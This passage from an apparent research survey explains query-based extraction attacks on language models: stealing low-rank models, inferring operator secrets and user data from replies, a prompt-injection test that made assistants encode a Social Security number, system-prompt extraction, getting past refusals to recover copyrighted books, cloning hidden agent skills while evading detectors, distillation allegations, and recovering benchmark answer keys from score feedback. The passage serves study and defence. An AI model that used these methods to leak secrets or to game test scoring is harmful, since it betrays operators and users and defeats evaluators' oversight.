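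None of this carries over directly to large language models. The methods for ReLU networks require changing the input by tiny amounts, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues also point out that language models have components these methods can't handle, such as attention, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers have fully extracted.

### Learning a whole low-rank language model

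Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that an outsider can learn an entire language model from sampled text alone if the model has low rank over whole continuations. This is a stronger condition than the low rank that comes from the hidden size, which applies only to the scores for the next token.

Suppose a model writes texts of T tokens. For each position t, imagine a table with one column for every possible beginning of t tokens and one row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank S if none of these tables has a rank above S.

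For example, a model might output only the letters a and b, and switch at random between two hidden states. In one state it outputs an a 90% of the time, and in the other 20% of the time. There are 1,024 possible continuations of ten letters, so each column of the table has 1,024 entries. But every column is a mixture of the same two lists of probabilities, one for each state the model might be in, so the table's rank is at most 2. A model of this kind is called a *hidden Markov model*, and if it has S hidden states, its table has rank at most S.

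In this setting, the asker makes *conditional queries*, submitting a beginning and receiving a random continuation but no probabilities. Liu and Moitra give a method that learns a close copy of any rank-S model. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy gives every possible event a probability within η of the true one. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in S, T, 1/η and the vocabulary size. The asker can then use the copy to generate any amount of text without further queries.

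Choosing the beginnings makes this feasible. Researchers believe that learning some hidden Markov models from random texts alone is computationally intractable. The main difficulty is that small errors can multiply with each new token, making long texts badly wrong. Liu and Moitra's method prevents this by solving an optimisation problem at each step to pull the estimate back towards a valid distribution.

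Liu and Moitra describe their setting as simplified, and a polynomial number of queries can still be enormous. If the number grew with the square of both the vocabulary size and the text length, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens would require about 10¹⁶ queries. The theorem also requires the rank to be low, which the design of modern language models does not guarantee.

Real models appear to have a related property. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices of logits from many combinations of prompts and responses and found that they had approximately low rank. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that models with this property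 can be learned from their outputs. However, such guarantees assume that the asker sees the full list of next-token probabilities, which most commercial interfaces don't return (*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*).

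## Recovering secrets from a model's context and training data

A language model can reveal private text from its *context* or its training data. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including an operator's instructions, stored notes about the user and the conversation so far. The model can also repeat some of its training data word for word. Recovering such text can take from one query to tens of thousands, depending on how strongly the hidden text affects each reply.

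### How a secret affects unrelated answers

Suppose an operator tells a model never to reveal the number 47, and a user asks it for 20 random two-digit numbers. If the model avoids 47, the number's absence from the list is only a weak clue, because any one list leaves out most numbers anyway. But if the model picked evenly among the other 99 numbers from 00 to 99, all of them would appear after about 513 picks on average, or 26 lists, and the secret would be the only number still missing.

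Real models pick some answers more often than others and may avoid the secret only some of the time, so an attacker must first learn how the model's replies vary with the secret. Fairoze and colleagues describe the attack as a *predicate inference game*. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether the secret starts with a 4. A challenger draws a random context and gives it to the model. The attacker sends k prompts, each of which can depend on earlier replies, and then answers the question. The attacker sees only the text of the replies, not log-probabilities.

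The attacker practices on the public model before the game, as described earlier, in what is called the *estimation phase*. Because the attacker makes up the secrets, they know the right answers and can estimate how likely each reply is when the answer is "yes" and when it is "no". During the game, they multiply the probabilities of the k replies under "yes", do the same under "no", and choose the answer with the larger product. This is the best possible rule if both answers are equally likely at the start and the estimates are accurate.

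There are too many possible replies to tabulate, so Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models as decoders. A decoder reads a reply and gives a probability for each value of each digit, so the yes-or-no question becomes a choice among ten values.

### Results on eight models

Fairoze and colleagues tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, using random secrets of one, two, four and eight digits. For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secrets and, for each secret, collected ten replies to each of 18 ordinary requests. They held out a tenth of the secrets for testing. All eight models refused every direct request for the secret.

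| Digits | Strongest results | Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always recovered on six models | 99% and 37% |
| 2 | Always recovered on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Slight leakage |
| 4 | 82% recovered in full on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chance |
| 8 | 41% of individual digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chance |

The last column follows the paper's summary, but the paper's first-digit results don't quite match it. With eight-digit secrets, the decoders recovered the first digit more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast still leaked some information.

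These are the best results from many combinations of requests and decoders. With two digits, every value in the test had also appeared in training, which is realistic because an attacker can try all 100. With four digits, almost none of the test values had appeared in training, so the decoders must have learned a general pattern.

The 82% result came from an adaptive method that sends one request per digit and bases each request on the digits found so far. With fixed requests, the decoders recovered 44% of Claude Opus 4.6's four-digit secrets. Fano's inequality implies that an 82% success rate on 10,000 possibilities requires at least 9.9 bits, or about 2.5 bits per reply on average across the four replies. The adaptive method lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure from 44% to 23%, possibly because one wrong digit misdirects all later requests.

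Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether facts about a user in a model's context can be inferred from its routine writing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote texts such as work emails with a random selection of 15 facts from one user's profile in its context. A trained decoder correctly flagged 64% of the facts that were present, but also 32% of those that were absent. This evidence is much weaker than the digit results and covers only one profile. In a separate prompt-injection experiment, the attacker's message instructed an assistant to encode a nine-digit Social Security number in its reply. The team recovered the complete number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

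### Does avoidance explain the leak?

Fairoze and colleagues propose that *suppression* causes the leakage. A model told to protect a value produces it less often than chance would predict, which shifts probability to other values. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secrets slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

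Contexts that held several numbers of the same length provide better evidence. On four models, the decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but recovered the unprotected numbers only at chance rates. On Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder read 64% of digits correctly when a long, formal policy protected the secret, but only 5% when the instruction was just "keep it private". The decoder had trained on a third wording, so a mismatch with its training may explain part of the drop. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the instruction's wording made little difference.

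The decoders must be picking up a broader change in how often the model produces each digit, not only the absence of one exact value. If a model avoided only 4731, the share of its four-digit numbers that start with 4 would fall from 10% to 9.99%, which nobody could detect in a list of 100.

Secrets also affect text that has nothing to do with numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models one-digit secrets, sent them 178 requests from real users and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text identified the secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 10% by chance. It isn't obvious why suppressing a digit would change the rest of the text this much.

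### Queries made in advance

The attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length, because each decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The operator must also have told the model to protect a particular value, since a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no specific value to avoid. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of the operator's instructions.

Other numbers in the context can make the attack much harder. In tests with several four-digit numbers present, the decoders recovered the full secret in 0.3% to 2.3% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is at least 30 times the chance rate but far below 82%. The extra numbers may not account for the whole drop, because the set-ups differed in other ways too.

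Fairoze and colleagues calculated the cost of the estimation phase at August 2026 prices:

| Secret and method | Training queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits, smallest useful amount | 4,000 | $54 | $209 |
| 2 digits, full amount | 10,000 | $134 | $523 |
| 4 digits, fixed requests | 10,000 | $250 | $572 |
| 4 digits, adaptive | 200,000 | $4,994 | $11,441 |
| 8 digits, adaptive | 400,000 | $18,146 | $33,374 |

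The attacker pays the $4,994 once per model and can then use the decoder against any deployment that meets the assumptions. Spending that much to recover a single four-digit PIN would not be worthwhile. Only the model's provider can see the training queries.

### Personal data in an agent's memory

An attack that manipulates the model can skip the estimation phase. In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) get a model to output an altered version of personal data from its memory, then work out a short list of candidates for the original. They tested 560 cases, including phone numbers, bank accounts and addresses, and counted an attack as successful if a list of at most 20 candidates contained the right value. A single attempt succeeded in 69% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 70% on Claude Opus 4.6.

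The attacker still has to find the right candidate, which took 5.45 trials on average. These trials happen wherever the data is used, such as a login page, so a limit on queries to the model would not apply to them.

Cui and colleagues report that the attack extracts more than 1 bit per query from GPT-5.4, close to their assumed reference value of 1.5 bits. They infer this from how fast the failure rate falls over repeated attempts, using Kaneko and Baldwin's log(1/ε)/I rule, which does not hold in general. The result doesn't measure leakage, because a successful attack narrows a random nine-digit number to 20 candidates with one reply, which takes 25.6 bits. The rate also drops after the first attempt, which cut failures from 100% to 30.5%, or 1.7 bits under the rule. The next four attempts cut them to 6.1%, or about 0.6 bits each.

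### Recovering hidden prompts

A hidden prompt is longer than a PIN, but it affects every reply. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes two situations. An attacker who intercepts the answer to another user's prompt has only that output to work from, while one who targets a service's system prompt can collect as many outputs as the query budget allows.

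Access to a model's log-probabilities makes hidden prompts easier to recover. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, 2025) compresses these outputs without losing much information, which is possible because they fill only a few thousand dimensions. This made it practical to train a decoder on the log-probabilities from many successive tokens. On one test set, the decoder exactly recovered 60% of hidden prompts, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

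An asker who already has a list of candidate prompts can choose the one under which the model's answers are most likely, as in the predicate inference game. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tested this with six possible system prompts, one of which had produced a set of ordinary answers. A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, scored how likely the answers were under each prompt. It chose correctly 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with thirty, against 17% by chance. The model that had written the answers identified every hidden intention from ten. Ten answers therefore contained enough information, and the base model's inaccurate probabilities limited its success more than the number of queries did.

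Attackers can also try to persuade the model to disclose its prompt. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try this on 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts for each. They report success on all 41, after an average of 4.8 turns of conversation for closed models and 1.3 for models that hobbyists had modified.

These figures are hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues didn't have the real prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if different approaches produced similar text, but a model could invent the same plausible instructions each time. The agent also reached the models through a developer interface, where the caller usually supplies the system prompt, so there may have been little hidden text to extract from some models. The researchers did check one prompt, from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, against a copy extracted from the software,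 and the two matched closely in meaning.

Longer system prompts are harder to recover. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing attack on 150 prompts, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of over 4,000. All five measures of accuracy fell as the prompts became longer and more structured. They fell further when the service showed only a final answer, without the reasoning or records of tool use.

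Measures of text overlap can also count an inaccurate copy as a success. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to access a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A "recovered" version that tells the agent to refuse to do so scores 0.84 on ROUGE-L, which would pass the 0.80 threshold that Kaneko and Baldwin used. A correct paraphrase scores 0.27.

### Repeated sampling of memorised text

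Extracting training text often means asking for the same continuation many times. Suppose that, given the opening of a passage, a model produces the memorised continuation with probability p. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the asker needs at least log(1 − P)/log(1 − p) tries to have a probability P of succeeding at least once. When p is 0.001, a 95% chance of success takes 2,995 tries. The first success takes 1,000 tries on average, but stopping at 1,000 gives a 63% chance of success.

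*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to show that single-query tests can miss memorised text. These tests usually make the model choose the most likely token at every step. In one example, the memorised text needed the second most likely token at one point, so repeating the test would never extract it. With ordinary random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the full 50-token continuation on each try. The continuation would take about six tries to appear on average, and 17 tries would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

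Someone who already has the passage and can see the model's probabilities can calculate p from one query, without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. An outsider looking for unknown text must sample and also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that recognising it is easy for credit card numbers, which the attacker can check elsewhere.

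The formula applies to one target at a time, and an average value of p can be misleading. In the attack on agents' memories, the first attempt succeeded in 70% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6. If every case had the same 70% chance on each attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed in 99.8% of cases. The measured rate after five attempts was 80%, so some secrets were easy to extract and others almost impossible.

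Long passages are best extracted in pieces. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it reproduces a 50-token passage correctly 61% of the time, but a 1,000-token passage only about once in 23,000 tries. Someone who can recognise a correct piece could instead extract the 1,000 tokens as 20 pieces of 50, which would take an average of 1.65 tries each, or about 33 tries in total.

Counting only exact copies can make p far too low. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the model had no chance of producing a passage exactly under the sampling rule, but an 86% chance of producing a version within five small edits of it.

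### Extracting whole books

Researchers can measure these probabilities directly on models with public weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) did so for 200 books and 14 models. The amount memorised varied widely, and Meta's large Llama 3.1 70B model appeared to have memorised several books almost entirely.

Commercial models hide their probabilities and often refuse to reproduce books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four that were then on the market. They supplied only a short opening, usually a sentence or two, and then repeatedly asked for more. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

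| Model | Attempts to get past refusals | Follow-up queries | Cost of follow-ups | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |

The last column counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so the matches are very unlikely to be coincidental. As a check, the team tried a novel published after the models' training, and every model failed at the first step. Most of the other books yielded far less than *Harry Potter*, usually 10% or under.

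The number of follow-up queries is a poor measure of how well a model had memorised the book. Ahmed and colleagues limited Claude's replies to 250 tokens, so each query returned about 150 words of the book, compared with about 1,000 from Grok. GPT-4.1's low score also doesn't prove that it had memorised little. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes answered a request it had refused earlier. The settings differed between models, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank them.

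Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models can reproduce even more after fine-tuning, which is additional training on a customer's examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on 81 books absent from the fine-tuning data. With 100 replies for each excerpt, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book by the paper's main measure, and the longest single passage exceeded 460 words.

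That measure counts any match of five or more consecutive words. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that five words are far too few to demonstrate memorisation, for which researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, adds that many of the matching words could come from the plot summaries.

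The current version of the paper by Liu and colleagues breaks down the matches by length, and the result largely supports the first objection. In tests on authors absent from the fine-tuning data, the matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the text, were in runs of 50 words or more. A few books were very different. In GPT-4o's output, runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor the summaries can plausibly explain. The paper's current version also adds controls that compare the books with unrelated ones, which measure coincidental matches but not matches that a model could assemble from a summary of the same passage.

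Cooper estimates that the replies from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book for about 25,000 queries. The method also needs a summary of every excerpt, which the researchers generated from the book itself. The method can show that a model has memorised a book, but it isn't a practical way to obtain its text.

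## Copying hidden functions and capabilities through ordinary use

Keeping a service's text hidden may not stop someone from copying what the service does. Its ordinary answers may contain enough information to write a program that gives the same answers, and that program can be just as useful as the text itself.

### A hidden rule for sorting documents

*Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (Hua, Xu and Li, 2026) studies *agent skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference data that an AI agent loads when a task requires them. A company can run the agent on its own servers and sell the answers while keeping the package private. Customers see only a short public description of what the skill does.

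Their worked example is an invented skill that labels documents as urgent, for review or normal. Customers know that the label depends on content and word count, but not how. One of them submits five documents:

| Subject | Words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Server outage | 300 | Urgent |
| Server reboot | 300 | Urgent |
| Budget review | 500 | Normal |
| Budget review | 501 | For review |
| Quarterly report | 600 | Normal |

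The two budget reviews differ by one word, so the hidden rule must require more than 500 words. The quarterly report is longer still but comes back as normal, so length alone isn't enough, and the document must also concern a review.

A customer who knew only that the threshold was one of 1,000 values could find it with ten documents by halving the range each time. This works only if every document is about a review. Other documents get the same label at any length, so the customer would learn nothing about the threshold from them.

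However, ordinary use can't guarantee an exact copy of the file, as Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Daydreaming*. Suppose two versions of a skill differ only in a passage that the agent never uses. Both give the same answers to every query, so no number of queries can help someone tell them apart better than by guessing. This doesn't matter to a customer who wants only the function.

### Copying 30 skills

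Hua and colleagues built an attack called SkillClone. A language model reads the public description, guesses which inputs matter, and sends ordinary tasks to the agent. The model then writes a program to reproduce the agent's answers, looks for inputs on which the program and the agent disagree, and repairs the program. The attacking model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about one cent per skill.

A copy proves little if the underlying model could have done the task anyway. Hua and colleagues therefore tested each model both with the skill and with only the skill's public description. With the skill, the model had to be right at least 60% of the time, and at least 25 percentage points more often than without it. The study includes 30 skills that passed this test on at least one of five models. Nine came from an existing benchmark, and the researchers collected the other 21 from public sources.

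The researchers judged the copies against a different standard, the *floor*, which is the score of a trivial program, such as one that always gives the most common answer. In the best of three tests on complete agents, where DeepSeek V4 Flash also ran the skills, copies of 18 of the 21 collected skills scored above the floor. Across all 21, the copies were right 81.5% of the time on average. This test used 162 queries per skill, about twice the 82 the researchers normally allowed for these skills.

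The figure of 18 slightly overstates how much hidden information leaked. In the same setting, only 13 of the 21 skills had measurably improved DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers, so at least five of the 18 successes were with skills that hadn't measurably improved its answers. Some of these skills may have helped undetected, because the researchers' software couldn't read many of the replies.

In another check that supports the main result, the attacking model wrote copies from the public descriptions alone, and 15 of the 21 scored no higher than the floor. One exception was a skill for counting working days, whose copy was right 73% of the time, presumably because the skill follows a common convention.

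Hua and colleagues also ran the queries through a detector designed to catch requests for a skill's text. It flagged all four openly suspicious requests they tried, but only 17 of SkillClone's 252 queries, or 6.7%. A filter that looks for copied text in the replies blocked none of them. At a rate of 6.7% per query, an attack of 82 queries would be flagged at least once about 99.7% of the time if flags were independent. But the test didn't measure how often genuine customers trigger the detector, so it's unclear whether an operator could act on a single flag.

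### Which functions resist copying

Large tables are hard to copy because one entry usually can't be used to infer the others. One skill converted descriptions of factory faults into standard codes using a 230-entry table. The attacker's 24 queries revealed three entries, and the copy scored 0%. A perfect copy of those three entries would have scored only about 2%. With the same number of queries, the attacker fully copied a price list with a few dozen tiers, after reaching 64% with six queries and 82% with 12.

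The attacker also needs to know which entries to ask for. If each query returned one entry at random, seeing all 230 would take about 1,400 queries on average. An attacker who could name the entries would need 230 queries, or fewer if one query could return several entries.

Rules that rarely apply are hard to find. A skill for detecting network intrusions reports a port scan (a search for ways into a computer) only if three measurements all exceed their thresholds. Changing one measurement has no visible effect unless the other two are already high enough. If each exceeded its threshold in 10% of random inputs, independently of the others, the rule would apply to one input in 1,000, and a copy without the rule would look 99.9% accurate on random inputs.

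The copy scored 50% on the study's test, in which half the inputs were malicious, so it did no better than always giving the same answer. When the researchers designed queries around the thresholds, the score rose to between 96% and 100%. Queries to the interface could therefore reveal enough information to copy the rule, but the attacking model had chosen the wrong queries.

An attacker may also miss an input that the public description leaves out. One skill calculated bonuses in the video game *Civilization VI*, where certain districts gain a point if they are next to a district called the Government Plaza. The description didn't mention this district, and the attacker often left it out of its experiments. Its copies' scores stayed at around 60%. After the researchers told the attacker about the bonus, its copy scored 100%.

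An attack can fail even when the attacker lacks very little information. A skill for comparing powerlifters of different weights used a published formula called DOTS, and the only secret was which formula it used. Choosing among the four formulas that Hua and colleagues name takes 2 bits. But the attacking model assumed the better-known Wilks formula, which agrees with DOTS to within about 1% for lifters between 60 and 125 kg. The copy therefore passed the attacker's own checks but scored close to 0% on the exact test. The two formulas differ by 5% to 6% at 40 kg and 200 kg, so queries about very light or heavy lifters could have exposed the mistake, though they would not have revealed the right formula to a model that never considered it.

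Procedures that depend on a long history of earlier inputs can be hard to copy even when every answer is correct. For a skill that simulated a computer's cache, the copy scored 13%, below the floor of 18%. An agent's errors can also protect a skill. When an agent answered only 12 of 24 queries about a factory control system correctly, the copy scored 0%, but it scored 100% when the researchers supplied the correct answers.

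### What 32 queries recovered

Tsai and colleagues report that their attack recovers 86.8% of a skill's capability with a median of 32 queries. Like SkillClone, the attack uses only ordinary tasks. An attacking model proposes competing guesses about the skill and designs a task whose result would depend on which guess is right. For example, to find out how a security tool sorts its warnings, the model can submit a minor event followed by a serious one and see which comes first in the report. If no task can distinguish between two guesses, the model sends no query.

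The 86.8% comes from the best of three models that ran the original skills, Kimi K3. The figure was 71.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 35.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures how much of the gap between having no skill and having the original skill the copy closed on five unseen tasks. For Kimi K3, agents passed the following shares of the checks on each task:

| Task | No skill | Copied skill | Original skill |
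|---|---|---|---|
| Protein analysis | 79% | 100% | 86% |
| Airport planning | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Purchase planning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network intrusion | 15% | 60% | 100% |
| Software audit | 54% | 93% | 79% |
| Average | 57% | 81% | 84% |

The copied skill was useful, but part of its score came from abilities that the original didn't provide. It beat the original on protein analysis and the software audit, which offset its weaker results elsewhere. Without credit for exceeding the original, it would have closed only about 66% of the gap. On network intrusion, agents with the original skill completed the whole task every time, while agents with the copy never did.

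The attack recovered few of the hidden details. Tsai and colleagues compared the skills copied from Claude Opus 5 with the originals, which contained 104 numerical constants and 31 rules based on thresholds. The copies had one constant exactly right and five to within 1%, and they reproduced one of the rules.

Raising the limit from 16 to 128 queries per skill helped only slightly, with copies from Claude Opus 5 passing 79% of the checks on average instead of 74%. The attack rarely came close to the higher limit and used about 29 queries per skill. In a separate set of tests with the default settings, copies from the same model passed only 39.5% of the checks, which is worse than having no skill. Tsai and colleagues warn against comparing that run with others, but the difference suggests that a single run doesn't reliably show how well the attack works.

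Customers learn more from each query when they can see which tools the agent used. With the same tasks, adding records of tool use raised the share of the gap closed for Claude Opus 5 from 71.6% to 87%. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes SigLeak, another attack that relies on such records. It compares an agent's actions with and without the skill.

### Distillation

The same approach can extend from one skill to a broad ability. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) measures how much of a stronger agent's advantage a weaker agent gains by copying it. A score of 0 means the weaker agent has not improved, 1 means it has caught up, and above 1 means it has overtaken the stronger agent.

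*Distillation* means training one AI model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Outsiders can also distil a private model, and *DistillGuard* (2026) defines their goal as getting the best possible student on the tasks they care about. This goal has no target score. If each doubling of the number of answers raised a student's score by 2 points, for example, going from 1 million answers to 16 million would add 8 points, and another doubling would add 2 more.

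The largest reported numbers of queries come from accusations by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

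Anthropic's later figures are larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) raised Alibaba's total to over 151 million between May and July. It also attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. Two days before that report, US agencies including the FBI accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting information from American models, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

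In July, a White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance and credited its own changes to the architecture, as reported in The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June allegation for the Chinese state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In September, China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless. It described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

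Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they don't measure how many answers went into training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, displayed the replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. It also says that another company, Zhipu, used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected.

The counts are even weaker evidence of how much the students improved. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* supports sanctions against the companies but acknowledges that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. Measuring it would require training the same student with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic reports that fewer exchanges than these were enough for significant gains in its own research, but gives no number.

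### Controlled tests of distillation

Controlled studies can isolate the effect of additional answers, though on a much smaller scale. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) varied the query budget from one to four times the size of its 5,231-prompt set. The attacker used the extra queries to sample more answers to the same prompts, and the student models became more accurate as the budget grew.

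The benefit of extra queries depended on the quality of the answers. The study also tested a defence that changes how the teacher picks its words, to make its answers less useful for training. The more strongly the defence altered the answers, the less the extra queries helped. At the strongest settings, extra queries made almost no difference, but the teacher also became much less accurate.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead varied the share of a teacher's answers that the defence altered. On two mathematics benchmarks, the students' accuracy hardly changed when the defence altered up to half the answers, but fell clearly at 75%. This doesn't prove that half as many answers would have been enough, since the students may still have learned something from the altered ones.

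These results can't show what 16 million exchanges would achieve. The study with 5,231 prompts used at most about 21,000 queries, roughly 760 times fewer. A student's progress could slow long before 16 million, or continue if the new prompts covered new subjects.

### Why these query counts have no common scale

The studies and allegations give very different numbers of queries:

| Target | Number of queries | What the number represents |
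|---|---|---|
| One threshold among 1,000 values | 10 | Proven minimum for guaranteed exact recovery with two possible answers |
| A skill, in Hua and colleagues' standard test | 82 | Budget chosen by the researchers |
| A skill, in Tsai and colleagues' test | 32 | Median used by one attack |
| Broad abilities of Claude | Over 16 million | Total exchanges alleged by Anthropic |

Only the threshold has a single correct value that the asker can confirm, so only its count has a clear end point. The 500,000-fold difference between 32 for a skill and 16 million for a broad ability therefore doesn't mean that the ability is 500,000 times harder to copy. For a skill, success depends on the test. The same copy from Kimi K3 closed 86.8% of the gap when Tsai and colleagues counted individual checks, but 72.7% when they counted completed tasks. For a broad ability, the student can keep improving and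 may overtake the teacher on some tasks.

Some queries also involve much more work than others. If the document-sorting agent accepted nine documents at once, each query could divide the remaining range into ten parts, and the customer could find the threshold in three queries instead of ten. But those three queries could require up to 27 documents, compared with ten if the customer submitted them one at a time. Tsai and colleagues' attack also submits cases in batches, and one exchange with Claude can return a long program or a detailed explanation.

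The number of queries needed also depends on what the copier already knows. Copying the working-days skill took few queries because the attacking model knew the usual convention. Likewise, a student model that is already good at mathematics may need fewer of a teacher's answers than one that isn't, so the count for a broad ability depends on the two models as much as on the ability.

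## Recovering hidden test answers from scores

In a benchmark, the hidden target is the answer key. The organisers compare each submission with the key and return *score feedback*, a number or verdict showing how well it did. Every score depends on the key, so a participant who collects enough scores can work out the answers and submit those instead of solving the problem.

### One label at a time

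Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and the server returns the exact accuracy of each submission. A participant answers "no" to everything and scores 61.3%. They change the first answer to "yes" and resubmit. The first label is "yes" if the score rises to 61.4% and "no" if it falls to 61.2%. Testing every label this way takes 1,001 submissions, including the initial all-"no" submission.

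The score can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most 9.97 bits. If all combinations of labels are equally likely, the counting bound is 101 submissions. Changing one label at a time gets only 1 bit from each score, so it is more efficient to test many labels together, as in Mastermind with two colours. The formula given earlier for that game, 2n/log₂ n, gives roughly 200 submissions for 1,000 labels, and the participant can write them all in advance. A fixed list can't be much shorter, because if the labels are random, each submission will almost certainly get between 450 and 550 right. Each score then carries only about 6 bits, so the list needs at least 166 submissions.

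An attacker who only wants a higher score can use a cruder method, the "boosting attack" described in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). The attacker submits random sets of answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 1,000 labels, the sets that beat 50% average only about 51.3%, but their small advantages add up in the vote. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) also used the sets that scored below 50%, by reversing their answers, and raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

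Testing labels one by one would have reached 100% in about the same number of submissions. But the boosting attack still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 labels. The attacker also doesn't need to know which labels count. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, only 4,000 of 12,000 labels counted towards the public leaderboard. The final submission scored well on those and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

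### Errors reported for each case

Feedback on individual cases exposes the hidden labels much faster than an overall score does. If the server marks each of the 1,000 answers right or wrong, a single submission reveals every label.

Hidden numbers are almost as easy to recover. If a guess of 10 has an absolute error of 3, the hidden value is 7 or 13, and a second guess of 20 shows which. The participant can do this for every case at once, so two submissions are enough for any number of cases.

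Recovery takes longer if the server combines the errors for several hidden values into one number, because each submission then gives only one equation per case. Suppose a case has three hidden values between 0 and 10, and the server returns the sum of their absolute errors. Submitting 0, 0, 0 returns 16, so the values add up to 16. Submitting 10, 0, 0 returns 22. If the first value is v, raising its entry from 0 to 10 changes its error from v to 10 − v, which changes the total by 10 − 2v. The total rose by 6, so the first value is 2. Submitting 0, 10, 0 returns 16 again, so the second value is 5, and the third must be 9.

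*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposes a rule that would block this method. University grading servers would return only coarse summaries, never labels or errors for individual cases.

### How often agents do this

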